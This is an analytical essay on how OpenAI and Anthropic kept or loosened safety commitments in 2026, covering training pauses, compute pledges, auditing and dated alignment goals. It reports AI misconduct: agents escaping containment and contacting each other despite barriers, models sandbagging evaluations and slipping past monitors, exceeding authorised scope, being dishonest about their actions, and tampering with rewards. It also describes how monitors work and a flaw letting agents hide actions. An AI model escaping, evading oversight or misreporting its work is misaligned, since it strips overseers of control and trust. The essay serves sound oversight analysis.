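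OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards shows a large improvement. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added bait to the hardest tasks from a hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With the production safeguards off, Sol pursued the bait in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

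It is much harder to say whether this was enough. OpenAI had not said beforehand what refusal rate would be too low, so no result could have obliged it to wait. The 91.5 percent figure also covers only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers check what users ask for, and OpenAI planned to cut off abusers it found later. To judge the protection as a whole, an outsider would need to know how often a determined attacker gets past all the layers together.

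OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, a burden that falls partly on customers.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it could get past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI says most of these results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often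 as they flagged Sol.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakened its own case. But monitoring was one of the protections it cited for the release, and a 50% drop in flags is less reassuring when the model has also become better at avoiding them. Three months later, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers be required to show that their models can be monitored before crossing the first shared threshold. OpenAI could not have released Astra in September if it had already been following a rule that each new model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last.

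### Two weeks in summer

The announcement of 18 August also covered a broader stop. After the July incident, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well, and for agents it often involves running code and using tools. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

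OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Its framework could have required a halt for Astra, but not for the other models that the pause covered, and no published rule called for a general stop after an incident. The pause was therefore largely improvised, though sensible. The public learned how long it had lasted once it was over.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no sum. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. Monitoring may turn out to be a larger expense than the two weeks of lost training, because it costs money for as long as it runs, while the training was lost only once.

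OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that the company did not say when the run would resume. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to see how the model behaved, validate the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment".

OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, on 28 August. It said on 1 September that it had done so because new safety and security requirements were in place. The same post includes the encouraging test results for Astra, but OpenAI did not report what the smaller runs had shown or how much evidence of alignment it had wanted to see. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the condition OpenAI had named was met before it lifted the hold.

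### Eleven days in September

Just over three weeks after that restart, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the July incident had proved insufficient.

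This time a published procedure did cover part of the response. In August OpenAI had announced that if its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This small if-then commitment has a clear trigger, a deadline and a required action. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is rare in these policies. But it applies to a single activity, and OpenAI went much further by stopping frontier training in general. The closest thing to a general rule was in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which described an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but a company can do that without pausing anything.

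OpenAI resumed on 1 October. The restart covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, and came 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI gave these grounds for it:

- It had cut its training environments off from the internet.
- It had set teams of AI agents to break out of them, and had fixed the flaws that the agents found.
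- It had improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting models down.

By exploiting OpenAI's configuration mistakes and flaws in open-source software that nobody had known about, the agents broke out, passed from one system to another and got onto the live internet. They also managed to contact each other despite barriers meant to keep them apart. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, and other companies benefited when OpenAI reported it.

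This was a serious test, and OpenAI was careful to conclude only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Harder routes may exist, and a capable agent with weeks of training time could attempt them. The result also depends on how hard the AI agents used as testers tried. In September OpenAI had found that Astra could hold back on a test undetected when told to. Nobody has reported that the agents did so here, but it is odd for a containment test to depend on the cooperation of the systems it is meant to contain.

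OpenAI's stated grounds for the restart all concern containment and monitoring. It did not claim that its models had become less inclined to escape. Relying on better containment is reasonable in the short run, since the September escape came through a containment flaw. It also means that OpenAI, which expects to solve alignment in time, was for the moment relying on containment and monitoring to continue.

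Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A senator who cited the pause in mid-October as proof that the industry could restrain itself would have been referring to one that had already ended. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

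According to InfoCom, OpenAI later cited its suspension of training and evaluation as a safety decision that had set it back against competitors. The suspension lasted only eleven days, but no rule required it, and it added to the delays in August. It is some evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, but weaker evidence of what the company would do after a third escape, when a stop might have to last for months.

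### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, shortly before the restart, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI named the model as an example of one that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

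This case comes closest to the promise about alignment. OpenAI had stopped in the summer and in September because its containment failed, and better containment allowed it to resume. If the report about the tests is right, GPT-6.1 Astra stayed off the market because of the model's own behavior.

OpenAI had stated the condition in advance, but loosely. In its post of 1 September, it required "a very high standard for alignment" for models with Astra's cyber abilities and praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. A month later, it apparently judged the successor by the same standard and accepted the result. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because it could have argued that "very high" was a matter of opinion.

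It is unclear how much holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI. The company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue from an improved version. A developer can hold back an update much more easily than a model its next year depends on. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6.1 Astra scored or what score it needed, so if the company releases the model in the spring, the public won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the standard. OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing both scores now.

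### Anthropic's pauses and the move to January

Anthropic also improvised. On 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Appendix A of its scaling policy did not require these steps, so they were voluntary. As with OpenAI's summer pause, the public could not observe them or judge whether they ended at the right time.

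The larger decision came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next frontier model. Anthropic had planned to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco instead reported a pause in the release of advanced models. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also describes a pause in release, although her article says that Anthropic had pushed back training.

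The difference between pausing releases and delaying pre-training matters when weighing Anthropic's decision as evidence. If Anthropic had paused releases, it would have had finished models that it declined to sell. Instead it postponed creating a new model, and it can go on selling everything it already has. However, Anthropic has not yet paid for the training run, which makes waiting easier than it was for OpenAI with Astra.

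Anthropic pushed its next model to January because it had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models and needed time to meet them, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic wants to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, partly by changing its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, moved staff to safety work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei regards it as typical of what AI now finds across the industry.

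So the November delay was not an emergency stop. Anthropic raised the standard and announced the delay at the same time, so it was not keeping a condition that outsiders could have read in October. Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he proposes, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic will not have turned its decision into a commitment until it does.

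If Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it can end the delay and begin pre-training. If not, it may extend the delay. This new condition has a date, which most promises about alignment lack. But Anthropic also sets the standard for meeting it, so if pre-training begins in January, outsiders will learn little beyond the fact that the company was satisfied.

Embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer, might be able to say more. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz thinks that neither it nor OpenAI is giving them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic could give the evaluators the list of requirements and let them publish, before pre-training starts, which ones it has met. They would not need to see every algorithm to do this.

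### What six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He said American models were generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic gave up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. These are upper estimates, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and may recover some of the time once training begins. It is also hard to verify that everything else was ready in November.

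Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed a more careful company, or one less likely to suffer an expensive disaster. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and over the preceding weekend rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours and some experts dismissed them, but they could have raised the share price on their own.

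The delay tells outsiders less about Anthropic's motives if the market rewarded it, because a cynical company would also delay training for six weeks if that raised its share price by 7 percent. But nobody could have counted on that reaction in advance. The rise also weakens the common excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a delay, since these shareholders did.

Shareholders can accept a short delay with a set date much more easily than an open-ended halt. The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines the harder case. In its scenario, Anthropic had relied on three independent arguments that its models were safe: they lacked the ability to do serious harm, they lacked the inclination, and monitors would catch them if they tried. Its researchers then discover that several of these arguments have failed at once. Because the company has a two-month lead, Appendix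 A obliges it to delay for up to two months, and it loses perhaps $2 billion in market value every day.

The daily figure is a guess, but it implies a loss of about $120 billion over the two months. According to the post, a company under such pressure would probably try the cheapest fixes before it stopped its training runs. A sincere developer could plausibly fail this way without anyone deciding to break a promise. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet faced anything like this in public, and the longest stops on record lasted weeks.

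Anthropic has also announced a smaller promise that will be easier to test. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try out a 14-day version of this rule. Two weeks is too short for much outside testing, and people could dispute which models count as "significantly more powerful". But the length of the wait does not depend on anybody's opinion about safety. If Anthropic publishes the date it finishes such a model and lets an evaluator confirm the date its researchers start using it, anyone can check whether it kept its promise.

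## Pledges of computing power, staff and money for safety

A developer may go years without facing the condition in its halt clause, but it uses chips, money and working hours every day, so outsiders could check a promise of resources almost at once if the developer let them. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power it had obtained by July 2023.

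OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after Sutskever and Leike had left. According to half a dozen people familiar with its work, the team had never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The team's regular budget was far too small to fulfil the pledge, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. These refusals suggest that the shortfall wasn't mainly due to the team's size, although about 25 people might have been unable to use so much computing power in the team's first year.

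These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike publicly supported part of their account, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

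### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording was looser than the original pledge because it left out "secured to date" and replaced the alignment of superintelligence with AI safety in general. They asked what percentage OpenAI was actually dedicating only if the answer was no, so the company could avoid giving a figure by answering yes.

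Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

OpenAI has a point that the pledge was never for the Superalignment team alone, because it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. Altman's wording lets the company count that other kind of work toward the pledge.

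### How much 20 percent was

OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, but a hypothetical example shows how much the wording of its pledge matters. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a total of 4,000.

| What the pledge might mean | Units for alignment | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
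| 20 percent of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent of the original chips, in each of the four years | 80 | 2 percent |
| 20 percent of all compute over the four years | 800 | 20 percent |

The largest amount is forty times the smallest. The words "secured to date" point to one of the two smaller amounts, unless OpenAI had already contracted for most of the later chips. Many people who heard "20 percent" probably pictured the largest.

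The schedule was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the example, a company that owed 20 units could provide 5 a year, or 1 in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, when 17 units would be only about 0.6 percent of the year's compute.

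If the *New Yorker*'s figure refers to OpenAI's compute at the time, the team was getting the equivalent of 1 or 2 units a year. That would be too little if OpenAI spread the spending evenly over the four years, but enough if it left most of the spending until the end. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise in its narrowest sense, even though it dissolved the team it had announced with the promise.

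Altman's broader definition makes the pledge even easier to keep. A developer that devoted 1 percent of its compute each year to routine safety tests of its products would use 40 units over the four years, twice the smallest version of the pledge. It could do so without running any new alignment experiments.

### What a checkable pledge has to fix

The **base** is the total from which the developer calculates its percentage. If the base is a fixed quantity, the pledge becomes less important as the company grows, whereas a share of all future compute grows with the company. The developer also has to say whether the total includes the chips that serve customers. The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a company puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.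 Safety research is then 5 percent of all the company's compute, but about 9 percent of the compute it uses for research.

The **period** needs a spending minimum for each quarter or year, because otherwise the developer can put off nearly all the spending. Delay may also make the spending less useful. In Gan's model, early safety research reduces the danger from every later advance, so under its main assumptions a company should spend proportionally more on safety early on. One scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and early safety research paid for by customers cuts this to 51 percent. Neither number is a forecast, but the reasoning is sensible, because research that finishes after the dangerous model does little to make that model safe.

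A pledge also needs to define what counts as safety work and give examples of work that doesn't. OpenAI could have written in 2023 that testing ChatGPT for bias, however worthwhile, would not count towards the 20 percent.

It also matters **who controls the allocation**. The Superalignment team had to request computing power from executives who were also responsible for OpenAI's other research and products. Kahn's sources thought that once Sutskever was gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to get these requests approved. A developer could instead let its safety researchers use the promised chips without further permission, and require the board to approve any exception publicly.

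Investors may also have a say in whether a company keeps its pledges, and a pledge is much less credible if somebody outside the company can secretly cancel it. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival build AGI was also a pledge of resources. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing that Microsoft could veto a merger under that promise.

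Finally, the pledge must specify **who audits** it and when they will publish the result. OpenAI's promise had no auditor, so the public depended on leaks. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, since the company had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI told the senators that it would no longer enforce these agreements unless they were mutual. An auditor with a duty to report would not have had to take those risks.

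Even with all five terms settled, people would want to know what the company gave up. Taking chips from customers gives them worse service without delaying more capable models, while taking chips from capability research delays those models. Gan finds that which source hurts customers less depends largely on how much of the compute used for capability research could serve them once that research ends. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, that share is high enough that taking chips from capability research hurts customers less. A legislator who hopes that a safety pledge will also slow the race should ask which source the developer intends to use.

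### A third of the budget

OpenAI's figure was lower than one that researchers proposed the same year. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The article, which also introduced the term "if-then commitments", appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that many of the problems needed dedicated research because improvements in models would probably not solve them on their own.

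The proposal has a clearer base than OpenAI's pledge because accountants already calculate budget totals. In Gan's example, research of both kinds uses 55 percent of the company's compute, and safety research uses 5 percent. If the company's budget were divided the same way, a third of the research budget would correspond to about 18 percent of all compute, so safety's share would have to more than triple.

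It is much less clear what a company could count toward the one third. Bengio and colleagues list interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and methods for testing whether models are aligned, but also reducing bias, making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks. All of this is useful, and the article was about more than alignment. But a company could reach one third mainly by selling cybersecurity tools and making its products more reliable, with very little left for controlling models smarter than people. The article includes no schedule or auditor, which is reasonable for a call to change priorities, but a developer that adopted its figure as a promise would have to add both.

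### Twenty percent again

OpenAI uses roughly 20 percent extra computing power to monitor its strongest models. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and since 7 August it has also applied it whenever Astra uses tools, according to Constantin.

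Constantin describes this as a fifth of the compute going to monitoring, which is slightly too high if "overhead" has its usual meaning. A job that needs 100 units of compute without monitoring needs 120 with it, so monitoring takes a sixth of that job's compute. Its share of the company's total compute is smaller still, because not every job needs monitoring.

This monitoring is overhead from running models that OpenAI does not fully trust. It may prevent a disaster, but it is not research into making the models trustworthy. It also grows with the work being monitored, so a developer that trains more dangerous models will automatically use more computing power for "safety". Suppose that in the fourth year of the earlier example, the jobs that need monitoring would use 810 units without it. Monitoring would add 162 units, more than eight times what the narrowest version of the 2023 pledge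 requires. If OpenAI counts all safety efforts, as Altman's wording allows, it could meet that version within weeks through monitoring it now has to do anyway.

### Moving people

Anthropic has offered staff rather than a share of its compute. In early April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

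Pausing most new features is a real sacrifice for a software company, but the 150 engineers were working on reliability, which customers would pay for anyway, and not on alignment. Anthropic did not present the move as an alignment project, so people who cite it as evidence about alignment are claiming more than the company did.

The staff transfers that Amodei described on 30 November bear more directly on the problem. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes the additional staff as technical employees.

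Moving senior people out of pre-training makes a company's next model harder to build, so it is stronger evidence of commitment than hiring extra safety staff with spare cash. The timing makes the sacrifice somewhat smaller, because Anthropic had just postponed pre-training until at least January and may have had less for some of these people to do. If they go back as soon as training starts, the company will have given up fairly little. Anthropic could make the transfer much more informative by publishing how many of them are still doing safety work in June, and how many work on alignment rather than security.

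The number of employees pledged also means little without a length of time. If 150 people move to safety work for two months, they contribute 25 person-years, while 100 people who stay for a year contribute 100.

The four claims compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | The one-third proposal | OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic's 2026 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | AI research and development budget | Compute used by monitored jobs | Number of people, with no total |
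| **Period** | Four years, with no schedule | None | From August 2026, with no end date | A few months in spring; no end date reported for autumn |
| **What counts** | Superintelligence alignment, later all safety efforts | A long list, including bias and cyberdefence | Monitoring | Mostly security in spring; alignment and security in autumn |
| **Who controls it** | OpenAI's leaders | Companies and public funders | OpenAI | Anthropic |
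| **Who audits it** | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### What an auditor could see

Compute is easier to audit than a developer's intentions. Gan cites research finding that compute can be detected and measured, that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one.

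An auditor could begin by checking the number of chips that a developer owns or rents against invoices and electricity bills. Ten thousand chips would supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. Developers use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and its logs can record who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. The auditor could add up the chip-hours in the logs and ask about any that are missing.

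The next step would be to adjust for chip quality, which matters if the *New Yorker* is right about the old hardware. If a safety team gets 20 percent of the chip-hours, but on chips a third as fast as everyone else's, it has only about 8 percent of the computing power.

To check the labels, the auditor could inspect the code and results of a random sample of the jobs that the developer calls safety research. If a fifth of those jobs were plainly something else, a sample of 20 would include at least one mislabeled job about 99 percent of the time. The auditor would not have to publish trade secrets, because the public only needs the totals, the definition of safety research and the number of jobs that failed inspection.

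Staff records are less reliable. An auditor can confirm that someone changed teams, but it is harder to confirm that she stopped helping her old one. Accountants can trace a budget precisely, but someone still has to decide which spending was for safety.

Deciding which work counts as safety is the hardest part of any audit, because some work belongs under both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models better behaved and also much easier to sell. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with vast amounts of compute. A system that could do alignment research at that level could probably do a lot of other AI research too, so the compute for building it might count towards a safety pledge while also speeding up the race to build more capable AI. Inspecting more jobs would not settle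 this, because the auditor and the developer could agree on every fact about a job and still disagree about whether it counts as safety work.

Gan finds that a company loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable.

A developer could partly solve the problem by separately reporting work that serves both safety and another purpose, and not counting it toward the minimum. This would exclude some valuable research, but the company could still do it. A proposal by the AI Futures Project, which Gan also discusses, offers another partial solution. It would require minimum shares of compute for customers and for *transparent* safety research. If outside researchers can read the results, they can judge whether the work was about safety, and a company would be embarrassed to present work on a better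 coding assistant as safety research.

### Effort and results

A developer could pass every one of these audits without making its models any better aligned, because research can fail and the amount spent on it is a poor guide to its results. Even with very little compute, the Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. With the full 20 percent, it might have found much more, or nothing more of use.

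Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 was real but incomplete. Besides moving the engineers, it froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as letting the model earn rewards by cheating, and put those back only after fixing them. Yet on 30 July the company reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by other organisations. It also thinks that flawed training environments it failed to remove may have contributed to the models' behaviour.

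To find out whether the clean-up had been worthwhile, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. This test is more informative than the number of engineers because it measures behaviour. But it compares Anthropic's ordinary models with one it had made worse on purpose, so it is better evidence that bad training environments are dangerous than that the ordinary models are safe.

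## Published criteria for success in alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, promised it a share of the company's computing power, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. The team no longer exists, but the goal is a rare case of a leading developer setting a date for solving alignment.

OpenAI gave some idea of what would count as success. It wrote that solving the alignment problem would include convincing the machine learning community with evidence and arguments. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. Outsiders could in principle check the first by surveying researchers and the second by counting the misaligned models that the methods missed.

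But OpenAI did not list the core problems, say how many researchers it had to convince, or say who would ask them. It also did not say how capable the aligned system had to be, although a method that works on a model as intelligent as a person may fail on a much more intelligent one. If OpenAI cited its progress on monitoring in July 2027 to claim that the core problems were mostly solved, and a critic disagreed because agents had escaped in 2026, nobody could settle the argument from what OpenAI wrote in 2023.

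### Tasks, measurements and arguments

A developer can define success as finishing a task, reaching a measured result, or getting an argument accepted.

Tasks are the easiest criteria to check. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to finish an internal report on its data retention policies by 1 April, and it finished on 29 March, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). But a company can complete a task without becoming any safer, and Anthropic could have finished this report on time whatever the findings were.

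A measured result is more informative, because a developer can try hard and still miss it. xAI set a lenient criterion of this kind when it required a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty. OpenAI seems to have compared models when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

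OpenAI could easily turn that comparison into a rule that every model must behave at least as well as the last one, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed it. But the rule would only preserve the standard the company started from. It would also let the danger grow, because a more capable model can do more damage even if it exceeds its permissions only as often as its predecessor.

An argument can cover risks that no single measurement captures. The developer combines its test results, its safeguards and its knowledge of how it trained the model into an argument that the risk is low. So far, the developer has usually also been the one to decide whether the argument is good enough.

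### How Anthropic graded its own goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are not binding, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised to report whether it met them and said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic (2026) also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted version, which means many people could notice if Anthropic reported its progress misleadingly.

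The table shows the goals that Anthropic had moved to its archive by 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Had started two by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Considered the goal met as of 8 July |
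| Analyse what extreme security would require | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Train and assess Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts incomplete |
| Match outside hackers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

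The jailbreak goal has the clearest test of success. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding ways past the classifiers that block help with weapons. It promised to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. It tested its automated system on eight questions from bounties run between April and September, each against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

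Anthropic was only moderately confident in February that it would meet this goal, so it could have failed. But the goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reported a comparison for only the biological ones. Anthropic also judged the result itself and had not yet published a detailed account. The result shows that Anthropic is good at finding holes in its classifiers, which should help it close them, but not how many holes remain. It also concerns people who misuse a model, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model is aligned.

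The goal that did concern alignment had a less clear-cut ending. Claude's constitution is a public document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic planned to keep the document current, check a sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the document, and assess whether Claude's behaviour matched the document's spirit. It planned to use interpretability research in these assessments and to test them on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

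On 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the constitution up to date and used interpretability in all its recent model assessments. It had also tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. That testing was one of the parts of the goal it had been highly confident of achieving. It had stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

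Anthropic was frank about these gaps, but "retired" is a generous word for a goal that was still unfinished after its deadline. It had a fair reason to drop a check that seemed redundant. However, the check was only meant to find problems that Claude could detect, so a clean result could mean either that the data was fine or that Claude couldn't detect its problems. Anthropic could help distinguish the two by planting known violations in the sample and counting how many Claude finds.

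As of 19 October, Anthropic had these dated goals:

- **15 December 2026:** publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators.
- **1 January 2027:** build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help.
- **1 January 2027:** move towards the "eyes on everything" monitoring of its own AI development.
- **15 January 2027:** publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
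- **1 July 2027:** complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements.

None of them is listed as an alignment goal. The "eyes on everything" system comes closest, since Anthropic wants it to catch bad behavior by models as well as people. The only promise with a time limit that Anthropic still lists under alignment is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anyone with both versions could check this, but a model may not follow the constitution its developer publishes.

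Anthropic says it is still considering which goals are most effective for alignment. That may be wise, because a badly chosen target can draw researchers away from better work. But it thinks AI could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to be consistently running systematic alignment audits by then. It no longer has a dated goal that anyone could use to judge whether those audits are good enough.

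### From the affirmative case to the strong argument

Under an older policy, Anthropic planned to judge alignment by a written argument, called an **affirmative case**, which it had to produce once a model could automate entry-level AI research. The company had to identify the main risks of misalignment and explain how it had reduced them "to acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a forum post comparing developers' policies. It therefore had to give positive reasons to think the risk was acceptable, and could not just report that nobody had found a problem. However, Anthropic did not specify what level of risk was acceptable.

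Anthropic started writing similar arguments before the policy required them. Its policy page says that when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did not want to rely only on its own uncertain judgement that its models had not crossed the threshold. It is sensible for a developer to carry out a duty when it can't tell whether the duty applies, though this is easier when the duty is to write a report than when it is to halt.

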